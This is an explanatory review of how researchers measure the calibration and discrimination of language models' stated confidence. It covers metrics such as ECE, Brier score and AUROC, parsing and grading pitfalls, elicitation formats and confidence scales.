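# How to evaluate the calibration of language models' confidence statements

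## What makes a stated confidence a good one?

A language model can state how likely its answer is to be correct. The statement may be a number ("90%"), a phrase ("fairly confident") or a choice, such as whether to keep the answer or withdraw it. Researchers call this stated confidence, or verbalized confidence. To evaluate it, they ask a model many questions, collect an answer and a confidence for each, grade the answers against a key, and compare the confidences with the grades. Most of the methods predate language models and come from weather forecasting, where forecasters check how often it rained on the days they gave a 60% chance of rain, and from psychologists' work on how well people judge their own knowledge.

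Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, followed this procedure with eleven models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six sets of questions that ranged from science trivia to the logic puzzles of the American law-school admission test. Their prompt asked for a confidence between 0 and 1. On multiple-choice questions each model had to spread its confidence over all the options, and the researchers took the option with the highest figure as its answer. Averaged over all the sets, the models put 88% on their favoured answer and got 79% right. Anyone who took the figures at face value would have expected 12 wrong answers in a hundred and met 21. (The companies behind these models have all released newer ones since, so the gap may not hold for current systems.)

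The person reading an answer is the most obvious user of its stated confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review evidence that people rely heavily on expressions of uncertainty when deciding how far to trust a model, and they warn that omitting those expressions may make people rely on the model even more. Software also uses stated confidence, as when an abstaining system withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, give the example of a clinical system that might reply "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts and leave the case to a clinician.

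A router uses confidence to decide where a question goes next. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) applies this to scoring students' work. A small model gives a score and a confidence, and only the doubtful cases go to a second model, which keeps the cost down. The doubtful cases can go to human graders instead, which in earlier research on short written answers could reduce serious scoring errors to zero on roughly half of the test data.

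An alternative to stated confidence is token confidence, which researchers compute from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer. Many users have no access to those probabilities. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a bare text interface provides only the statement. The main argument for stated confidence is therefore convenience, and how good it is remains an open question for each model and each way of asking.

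### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whether or not the percentages match accuracy. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity.

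A respondent can have perfect discrimination and very poor calibration, or the reverse. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a respondent who says 100% on every correct answer and 99% on every error. Discrimination is perfect, because anyone who knows the pattern can tell all the correct answers from the errors. Calibration is very poor, because nearly all the answers given at 99% should be right and all of them are wrong. In contrast, a respondent who gets 60% of the questions right and says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but those confidence statements don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

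Evaluators mostly use three overall measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better for both. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

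The table applies all three to invented respondents who each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The middle row is an example from *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a standard guide to these measures in psychology. The ECE column groups answers by their exact confidence.

| Respondent | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.0 |
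| 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

A model can reach an ECE of zero without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, by always stating a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as its reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE.

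Real models produce milder versions of both patterns. In data that Steyvers and Peters reproduce, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.78 on multiple-choice questions but was clearly overconfident. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found something close to the constant respondent. They compared the stated confidence of small Qwen2.5 models with the agreement among ten answers to the same question. On 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the models' average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated figure never rose above 50%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity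 Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports data sets in which an AI's confidence was much the same on correct and incorrect predictions.

The choice between stated and token confidence can depend on whether discrimination or calibration matters more. According to Steyvers and Peters, studies consistently find that token confidence discriminates better. But when Michael and colleagues compared the two on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, stated confidence often had slightly better calibration. Their comparison is a little unfair to token confidence, because a model that reasons in writing may name its answer before the final choice, which distorts the probabilities the researchers read at that choice.

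Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. Someone with a record of graded answers can learn to read the first respondent's 99% as "wrong", but no relabelling helps with a respondent who says 60% every time. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* proves that a strictly order-preserving rescaling of confidence does not change the trade-off between how many answers a system gives and how many of those are wrong. An abstaining system or a router with a well-chosen threshold can therefore work even when every confidence figure is too high, provided the ranking is sound.

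A reader who sees one answer with "99%" beside it usually has no track record to show what 99% means for this model. Servajean and Servajean therefore treat both calibration and discrimination as vital wherever a model reports to a person, because the user will misread a poorly calibrated figure and learn nothing from one that doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. An AI system that acts alone only has to estimate its uncertainty, not communicate it.

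Even a well-calibrated confidence signal can force a system to withhold many correct answers if it discriminates poorly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes calibration as matching the average error rate and discrimination as identifying which answers are wrong. It simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, in line with the average in the literature it reviews, for a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the system has to discard 52% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would give about 360 correct ones and 19 wrong ones, and withhold 390 correct ones.

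### Answering and judging the answer

Neither property requires a model to be good at answering. A model that gets 5% of its answers right and states 5% confidence each time is well calibrated. Psychologists distinguish the first-order task of answering from the second-order task of judging the answer (many papers write "type 1" and "type 2"). In one experiment by Servajean and Servajean, the first-order task was to decide whether a sentence expressed a positive or a negative sentiment, and the second-order task was to rate confidence in that decision on a five-point scale. Some evaluations contain only a judging task. For one of the six question sets used by Michael and colleagues, the models only rated answers that came with the data, half of them deliberately false. Such a test measures how well a model judges answers other than its own.

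Answering questions and judging those answers are different tasks, but poor performance on the first limits performance on the second. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone guessing at random between two options. Half of the guesses are right, but only by luck, so the guesser has no basis for telling the right ones from the wrong ones. Psychologists therefore also use metacognitive efficiency, which compares discrimination with what the information behind the answers would allow.

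The measures do not assume that a model has an inner life to report on, though words like "metacognition" and "self-monitoring" may suggest it. They do not need that assumption for people either. As Fleming and Lau stress, an experimenter scores confidence against the world and has no access to what the subject experiences. Someone who vividly hallucinates a target and is sure of having seen it is scored as making a confident error, however real the experience was. Cacioli (2026) takes the same position in *Screen Before You Interpret*, which borrows a procedure from clinical personality testing. He calls the transfer "structural" and does not claim that models experience doubt. He adds that signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, works for any detector.

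Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model when it produces a confidence. Steyvers and Peters note that human confidence probably rests on a second evaluation of the evidence behind a decision, and that language models may not make such an evaluation unless a prompt asks for one. Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and they report the view that models have no metacognition and only reproduce patterns from their training text. The answer matters for explaining why a model is overconfident, but it does not affect the model's ECE or AUROC.

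### The steps of an evaluation

Before computing any of these measures, an evaluator can check that each confidence really came from the model and that each grade is right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats a program's inability to extract a usable confidence from a model's free text as a separate kind of failure, because it occurs before there is any calibration to compute.

Another step is a validity screen, which checks for response sets (fixed ways of responding that ignore the item, such as high confidence on everything) and for any sign that confidence is related to correctness. The overall measures and a breakdown by domain come next. Results can differ a good deal between domains. The models in Michael and colleagues' study were overconfident by 9 points on average, but they were mostly underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension and overconfident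 on logic puzzles.

Researchers take these steps in different orders. Cacioli, an independent researcher, recommends doing the audit first, then the screen, and using no other measure until the screen is done. Fleming and Lau, writing about human confidence, lend this some support. They hold that high confidence is meaningful only once there is evidence of reasonable discrimination. Ghosh and colleagues also put checks first. One model in their study used essentially two of the five confidence labels, so under a rule they had fixed in advance, they dropped its stated confidence and left the planned comparison untested. Michael and colleagues went from cleaning their data to overall measures and single question sets. They reported no separate screen, though their plots still showed confidence rising with accuracy.

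The screen may not need to be a separate step, since a confidence interval around the AUROC already shows whether confidence tracks correctness. Cacioli concedes that his screen is no more sensitive than a direct test of that link, but it also shows the reason for a failure. His paper is a preprint, and its corrected version of November 2026 withdraws several headline results of the first. He settled the current rules on the same data he applies them to, and nobody has yet tested them on held-out data from keep-or-withdraw questions.

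It is also unclear at what stage to break the results down by domain. Cacioli found that a verdict reached with one kind of question and confidence format did not hold for another. This is a reason to screen each domain separately. But each domain contains only a fraction of the model's errors, and the screen is often inconclusive when there are few errors.

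## Are the confidences and grades recorded correctly?

A parser extracts the answer and the confidence from a model's text reply, and a grader compares the answer with a key and marks it 1 or 0. AUROC is then computed using only the confidence and the grade from each reply. If a model declines to answer, leaves out its confidence or phrases a correct answer in an unexpected way, the software may still enter a value, and nobody looking at the finished table can tell it from a real one.

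The best-documented cases come from Cacioli, who traced several of the results he has withdrawn to errors of this kind in his own data.

### Declined questions

Cacioli tested 20 models on 524 questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. Most questions had two options and an answer key, but 72 asked for an answer in free text. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, declined to answer 71 of those 72. For each of those 71, the test software recorded its default response, "keep" and "bet", and the grader marked the answer wrong.

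This gave R1 71 errors that it seemed completely sure of. On the other 452 questions it made only six errors and withdrew 95% of its correct answers. Put together, the two sets of responses looked like a model that was sure when wrong and unsure when right. The first version of the paper reported a correlation of −0.80 between confidence and correctness. It also claimed that only 11% of the most confident tenth of R1's answers were right. Without the free-text questions, the correlation is +0.03, and accuracy stays near 98% however many of the less confident answers a system discards. Cacioli has withdrawn the claim that R1's confidence is inverted. (His corrected screen still rejects the signal, because a filter that discards nearly every correct answer is no use.)

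R1 was not the only model affected. The battery produced 142 non-answers in all, and 139 of them carried the same "keep" and "bet".

A low default can instead make a model look better than it should. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) counts a confidence as 0 when the parser can't read it, which happened on up to 5.9% of the questions for one of the methods it compares. If the answer is also wrong, that 0 gets a perfect score. Refusals raise the same problem, since a refusal with a confidence of 0 scores as well as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Under another method, a Mistral model declined to answer 34.5% of the questions in one set.

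Michael and colleagues instead dropped every reply they could not parse. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not decided in advance how to score a hedge. They then kept only the questions that every model had answered. This avoids inventing data and compares all the models on the same questions, but it also removes some of the clearest expressions of doubt.

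A refusal may be good evidence that a model knows its limits. In *MIRROR*, a benchmark of self-knowledge in 16 models, Wang (2026) uses the option to decline as one of five measures of confidence, expecting models to skip more questions where they make more errors. Cacioli excludes declined questions because there is no answer for the confidence to be about. The two approaches are compatible, since an evaluator can leave declined questions out of the calibration figures and still report how many there were and which ones.

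### Substituted confidences

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) asked each of 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The prompt asked for a letter after the word "Answer" and a number from 0 to 100 after the word "Confidence". If the parser found no number after "Confidence", it used the first whole number between 0 and 100 anywhere in the reply. If there was none, it recorded the confidence as 50.

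The first version of the atlas recorded a confidence of 50 for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 980 of the 1,500 questions, and treated these values as the model's own although the model had not stated them. It reported an AUROC of 0.530, close to chance, and the most variable confidence of any model in the study, and presented the combination as a distinct kind of failure. On the 518 responses with a genuine confidence and a readable answer, the AUROC is 0.800.

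A rough calculation shows why the difference is so large. AUROC compares every correct answer with every error. Since only 35% of the confidences were genuine, both confidences were genuine in only about 12% of those pairs. The default fell on right and wrong answers about equally often, so the other 88% of pairs average about 0.5. The expected AUROC is therefore 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.50, or about 0.54. It would have been only about 0.56 if the genuine confidences had ranked every correct answer above every error.

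The 0.800 figure comes from the 518 responses that stated a confidence, which are not a random sample of the questions. The share of missing confidences ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, a wider spread than chance would readily produce (p = .002). Accuracy was about 90% with or without a stated confidence, so the model does not seem to have left it out mainly on hard questions. Still, whatever led the model to leave out a confidence could also affect how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so the 0.800 may not hold for the other responses.

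A default confidence of 50 is easy to miss because a model could have stated that number. Cacioli could identify the substituted values because the raw replies showed that GPT-oss-120B never stated 50. Recording a blank instead of 50 would have made the problem obvious from the start.

Parsers can also pick up a number that the model wrote but didn't give as its final confidence. R1's output includes its reasoning, and the atlas parser took the first confidence it found there. On 82 questions, this differed from R1's final confidence. Using the final confidences instead changes R1's AUROC only from 0.769 to 0.766. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models revise probabilities, avoids this mistake by reading the last answer in the reply.

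GPT-oss-120B is an extreme case, but missing confidences are common. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) could not extract a confidence from 27% of replies when it asked for a score from 0 to 100, or from 13% when it asked for a 1 or 0. The failure rate fell to 0.01% when it read the probability of the "1" instead of parsing the text.

### Correct answers that count as errors

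The 72 free-text questions in Cacioli's battery had a second fault. The grader looked for matching strings of characters, so it rejected "H₂O" when the key had "H2O", and (1+√5)/2 when the key had "golden ratio". Of the 168 errors it recorded, 83 were correct answers in a different notation (73 under a stricter regrade). The models had kept 80 of those 83 answers, so the grader made 80 cases of justified confidence look like overconfidence. It also accepted some wrong answers, such as 2.7141 for 2.7183. Cacioli dropped all 72 questions from his main analysis.

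A grader can be much harsher on one model than on another. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) collected 224,000 answers to factual questions from four small open models and studied the models' token confidence. The scorer accepted only answers that matched a listed correct answer exactly or almost exactly, so it rejected many full sentences that contained the right name. Human judgments of 1,200 of the answers showed that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

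The fix was to accept any answer that contained a listed answer word for word. Agreement with the human judgements rose from 0.76 to 0.86, with 1.4% false positives. The table shows the results on trivia questions before and after the change.

| Model | Accuracy, old grades | Accuracy, corrected | AUROC, old grades | AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.428 | 0.478 | 0.839 | 0.847 |
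| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.427 | 0.560 | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.543 | 0.584 | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.747 | 0.760 |

Under the old grades, Mistral had the lowest accuracy and the best discrimination of the four models. After the correction, it ranks third on both. An earlier version of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the better its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones, with the accuracy and discrimination rankings in exactly opposite orders. That relationship is now weaker on the trivia questions and absent on the second question set. The corrected grades still contain errors, since about 18% of the answers that the new scorer rejects are correct, and this rate still differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

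### When grading errors change the ranking

Some grading errors only blur the results, while others favour one measure of confidence over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out the difference. Let p be the share of answers graded correct that really are correct, and q the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. If the grading errors have nothing to do with confidence, their formula simplifies to:

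measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

With p at 0.95 and q at 0.75, for example, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.71. The same shrinkage applies to every confidence measure computed on the same graded answers, so with enough data the best measure still ranks first. But if a grader misses more of one model's correct answers than another's, p and q differ between the models, and even random grading errors can put the models in the wrong order.

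Grading errors are worse when they correlate with confidence. If a grader tends to reject correct answers that also have low confidence, low confidence appears to predict mistakes the model didn't make, and the confidence measure's AUROC is too high. Answer length can cause this. One common confidence measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers get lower confidence. Many automatic graders score the overlap between an answer and the reference, and extra words lower that score too.

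Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence measures with seven graders, on four models and four question sets. Answer length was competitive with real confidence measures when the graders relied on word overlap or on numerical representations of the text, but it came last when another language model did the grading.

Mistral's figures in the table point to the same kind of error. Correcting the grades lowered its AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. Random grading errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, so if the errors had been random, correcting them should have raised it. The drop suggests that the correct answers the old scorer rejected mostly had low token confidence.

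Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as the grader, because model judges agreed best with human raters on a sample of 450 answers. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven model judges on 330 constructed cases with known grades. Each judge got at least 96.7% right, compared with 63.3% for a rule-based program that could not record "no choice". But an audit in the same paper found that some answers had been cut off at 2,000 characters before grading.

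Model judges could also have biases that matter especially for stated confidence. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style might affect both the judge's grades and the confidence, and they warn against using the same model to grade answers and produce confidences. They did not test this, and their experiments covered token probabilities, repeated sampling and trained classifiers, but not stated confidence.

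If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect grader will mark some answers incorrectly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, uses a model judge that accepts equivalent formats such as decimals and fractions, but its answer key was not always fully checked. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers also accepted an exact-answer question only if every model they tried had failed it. A question with a wrong key is more likely to pass this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. After release, the organisers offered rewards for error reports and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

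### How to audit the data

An evaluator can guard against most of these errors with five steps. The evaluator should make the exclusions and check the grades before computing any measure of calibration or discrimination.

1. Separate what the model wrote from what the software added. Leave missing values blank, exclude declined questions and substituted confidences from the scores, and report the number of each for every model. An overall rate can hide a great deal. Substituted values made up 2% of the records in Cacioli's atlas but 65% of GPT-oss-120B's. Wang reports a parse failure rate of 5.9%, with a range from 0 to 16%.

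2. Test whether the exclusions are random, by comparing their rate across domains, prompts and levels of accuracy. *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's yes-or-no judgements, could not read 7% of 84,088 replies. The rate ran from 6.3% to 9.7% depending on the earlier messages, far too large a difference for chance in a sample of that size. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead assumes that failures are random, but excludes any test condition in which they exceed 30%. GPT-oss-120B would not have passed that rule.

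3. Recompute the result with the gaps filled in unfavourably. *Hearsay or Fact?* asks the model once more, records a second failure as missing, and then substitutes whichever value does most damage to the conclusion. In *AMEL*, the main effect of −0.17 standard deviations became −0.03 or −0.32, depending on how the gaps were filled, so its direction held up but its size did not. This test can't rescue a result when most of the data are missing. For GPT-oss-120B, the pair calculation above would allow an AUROC anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.98.

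4. Check a sample of grades against human judgement. The sample should include answers from every model, both those graded right and those graded wrong, and the raters should not know which model or grade they are looking at. Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each answer and told them to judge only whether it meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge. That exposes a bad grader but not a bad key, which takes someone who can solve the question.

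5. Release the raw replies with the parsing and grading code. Cacioli's atlas comes with a script that runs the parser again over the original outputs and reproduces all 47,151 records, and he says that such openness made the substituted values possible to find. His battery is less open. For the 452 two-option questions, on which the corrected verdicts about keeping and withdrawing rest, the release contains the key but not the models' replies. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that the default that made R1 look inverted also occurs there.

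## How much does the result depend on how confidence is asked for?

A correctly recorded confidence still depends on the prompt that produced it. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini the same factual questions with several different prompts. The model answered 97% of the questions when simply asked for an answer, and 29% when told to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. It answered 56% when the prompt asked for a confidence, announced points for right answers and for abstaining, and listed principles such as truthfulness. An evaluator who tried only one of these prompts could mistake the resulting answer rate for a fixed property of the model.

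### Forms of elicitation

Elicitation is the prompt, scale and procedure by which an evaluator obtains a confidence statement. These are the main forms:

| Form | Sample prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct", as a decimal between 0 and 1 | A probability in the same reply |
| Number after the answer | "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100" | A number in a later reply |
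| Keep or withdraw | "Here is your answer. Do you want to keep it or withdraw it?" | A yes or no |
| Bet | "You gain a point if your answer is right and lose one if it is wrong. Do you bet?" | A yes or no at known stakes |
| Rating of a supplied answer | "Someone proposes the answer 'Lyon'. How likely is it to be correct, from 0% to 100%?" | A number for an answer the evaluator chose |

The first prompt is an excerpt from the one in Kim and Kang's *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). The second comes from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which sends it as a separate request after the model has answered. The other three are illustrations. A model can also give its confidence in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its own answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost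 certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

When a model chooses whether to keep or withdraw an answer, the evaluator learns whether its confidence is above or below some threshold, but the model sets that threshold. Evaluators can try to set it themselves by stating payoffs. Zong and colleagues announced +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. In an even-stakes bet where declining earns nothing, the threshold is 0.5.

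Models don't follow these thresholds exactly. If GPT-5 mini had answered only when it had at least a 70% chance of being right, at most about 30% of its answers would have been wrong, but 35.5% were. Without payoffs, models' thresholds for answering can differ widely. With the prompt that permitted "I don't know", Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

Zong and colleagues also asked for a best guess after every "I don't know", to check whether the withheld answers were correct. Under the payoff prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its errors and 19% of its correct answers. Withholding the same number of answers, starting with those given the lowest stated confidence, worked slightly better (66% of errors and 18% of correct answers). The payoff prompt did better on the other two models.

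An evaluator can supply answers to test a model's confidence in ones it would not have chosen. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) has models rate each of four options in turn. Confidence is measured either as a stated percentage or by P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. Kim and Kang report that the study found chat models more confident in their own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user.

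Researchers can compute token confidence for any string of words placed after any text, without asking the model how confident it is. This makes it look like a more objective measurement.

### Token confidence and the text before the answer

Kim and Kang tested how far token confidence depends on the preceding text. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (two Qwen models from Alibaba, two Mistral models, and Llama-3-8B) and four question sets, which gives 20 combinations. Each model gave its answer and a stated probability in one reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, stated confidence and grade fixed, and measured the answer's token confidence with different text in front of it. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers were not penalised for their length.

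| Signal | Text before the answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Original prompt | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence | Question, then "Answer:" | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence | Question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token confidence | Original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a much higher AUROC than token confidence when token confidence is read after a bare question, but a lower one when token confidence is read after the prompt that produced the answer. The average size of the gap between the two signals was 0.145 after a bare question, and switching to the original prompt changed the gap by 0.189. The better signal changed in 13 of the 20 combinations, and 8 of those changes were clear of sampling noise. Since AUROC depends only on rank order, the switch must have changed how token confidence ranked the answers.

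The ECE column appears to show no effect because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In individual combinations, the ECE gap moved by 0.287 on average, compared with an original gap of 0.304, and the signal with the lower ECE again changed in 8 of 20. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The lower figure is close to the accuracy of a model that gets most questions wrong, while the higher one is closer to the accuracy of a model that gets most of them right. After the original prompt, token confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of 10 cases where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%.

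Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding that instruction to the question changed the AUROC gap from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of token confidence. The request for a probability hardly affected the ranking. A likely explanation is that chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so without the instruction a two-word answer is improbable whether or not it is right.

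The headline figures therefore also depend on a rather unfavourable baseline. When Kim and Kang started from the short-guess instruction instead of the bare question, the shift fell to 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and no change in which signal was better could be distinguished from noise. On multiple-choice questions, where even the baseline prompt asked for a single letter, the AUROC shift averaged 0.043 and the better signal never changed. But published comparisons do differ in whether the prompt used to obtain the token or sampling score asks for confidence. Of the fifteen methods in the twelve comparisons that Kim and Kang examined, nine used a prompt that didn't and six used one that did. For four of the fifteen, the context wasn't fully reported.

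The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and about the same when the prompt asked for a percentage. It was smaller in base models, which have had no chat training. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers, or answers that follow written reasoning.

Earlier turns of a conversation can also affect the result. *Not One Belief* (2026) compares several confidence signals before and after a user argues with the model's answer. Before the pushback, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance (0.564), while token likelihood and P(True) were both near 0.85. Afterwards, stated confidence scored 0.729 and token likelihood 0.630, so the ranking of these two signals depends on whether they are measured before or after the pushback.

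### Confidence in supplied answers

Kim and Kang also used supplied answers to test what affects stated confidence. They wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. For each question, they compared the model's confidence in the reference answer with its confidence in a plausible wrong answer that another model had given. Across 12,540 such pairs, confidence was on average only 0.056 higher for the correct answer. It was the same for both answers in 46% of pairs and lower for the correct answer in 22%.

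The models' confidence did depend on the answer, since they gave only 0.183 to a reference answer taken from an unrelated question. But it also depended on how the answer was written. TriviaQA, one of the question sets, lists several acceptable forms of each answer, and the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. When the correct answer was written in the alternative form, they gave the plausible wrong answer 0.019 more confidence than the correct one. The models also use the standard form far more often themselves, so familiar wording may explain part of the difference.

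However, the 0.056 was measured on hard questions. A pair exists only if some other model got the question wrong, and the tested models answered 24% of these questions correctly. A model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for preferring the correct one. The figure is therefore a reason to be cautious about using a model to check other sources' answers to hard questions, but it is a poor estimate of how stated confidence performs in general.

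When a model had answered a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much confidence as the correct answer. The prompt did not identify who gave each answer. Kim and Kang suggest that the model may be agreeing with the answer it would have given.

### Rewording the prompt

Small changes of wording seem to matter much less. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared confidence across answers with the same meaning. Their robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation of confidence across the versions. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on science questions and 0.98 on questions about lesser-known facts, so it typically varied by one or two percentage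 points.

Stated confidence also hardly changed when the answer did, which makes that stability less reassuring. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers that paraphrased each other. On the same two question sets, stated confidence differed by 0.03 and 0.07 more, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True).

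Confidence that doesn't depend on the answer can still score well overall. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave each question a difficulty and set confidence to the chance of a correct answer at that difficulty, whatever the answer was. These confidence values had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A user could use them to see which questions are hard, but not to choose between two answers to the same question.

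Their test varied the instruction to answer, not the request for confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) changed the request for confidence in two ways with GPT-5.2. Telling the model to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference, and reversing the labels at the ends of the scale slightly lowered the paper's measure of confidence quality.

### Scales and round numbers

Dai and Wang mainly study the scale on which models state their confidence. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its stated confidences, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and got 79% of those right. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, and the two Llama 4 models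 stated 90 most often.

Clustering limits how confidence scores can be used. If two-thirds of a model's answers carry a confidence of 100, a system that abstains below a threshold must give all of those answers or none. Models also differ in which round numbers they give most often, so a difference in their average confidence may partly reflect this.

Dai and Wang changed the limits of the confidence scale to see whether the models were using it as instructed. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the models stayed near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's confidences covered 3.1% of the range. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B went clearly outside the limits in 21% of its replies. At least 58% of every model's confidences on that scale were still multiples of five.

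Dai and Wang recommend a 0–20 scale, which gave better results than 0–100 for every model they tested on both. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for clustering. Their main measure is meant to compare the quality of a model's confidence with its performance on the task, but they calculate both parts from the same confidence ratings. They also report a lower ECE on the 0–20 scale. For GPT-5.2 on exam questions, it was 0.054, against 0.082 on the 0–100 scale, when the answers were grouped into confidence ranges of equal width. With equal numbers of answers in each group, the figures are 0.048 and 0.051, so most of the advantage depends on how the answers are grouped.

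*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* trained versions of Qwen3-8B to state confidence in different formats. After the paper's full training procedure, scales with 21 and 101 values had nearly the same AUROC on mathematics (0.861 and 0.863), and the finer scale had the lower ECE. Three verbal labels did worse, with an AUROC of 0.796. A very coarse scale seems to lose information, but there is little evidence that 21 values work better than 101.

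The same paper examines why the clustering is hard to remove. It calls the distribution of confidences before calibration training the model's "confidence prior". In three small reasoning models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was mostly high for wrong answers as well as right ones. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with the Brier score as a penalty, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

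Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces. The paper shows that the push towards a given value equals the probability of producing it, multiplied by the difference between its expected reward and the average. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model gives a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of samples and 0.30 in the rest. The expected penalty is 0.63 for 0.95 and 0.21 for 0.30, but the push towards 0.30 is only about 0.004 because the model rarely produces it. If the model produced the two values equally often, the push would be about 25 times as strong.

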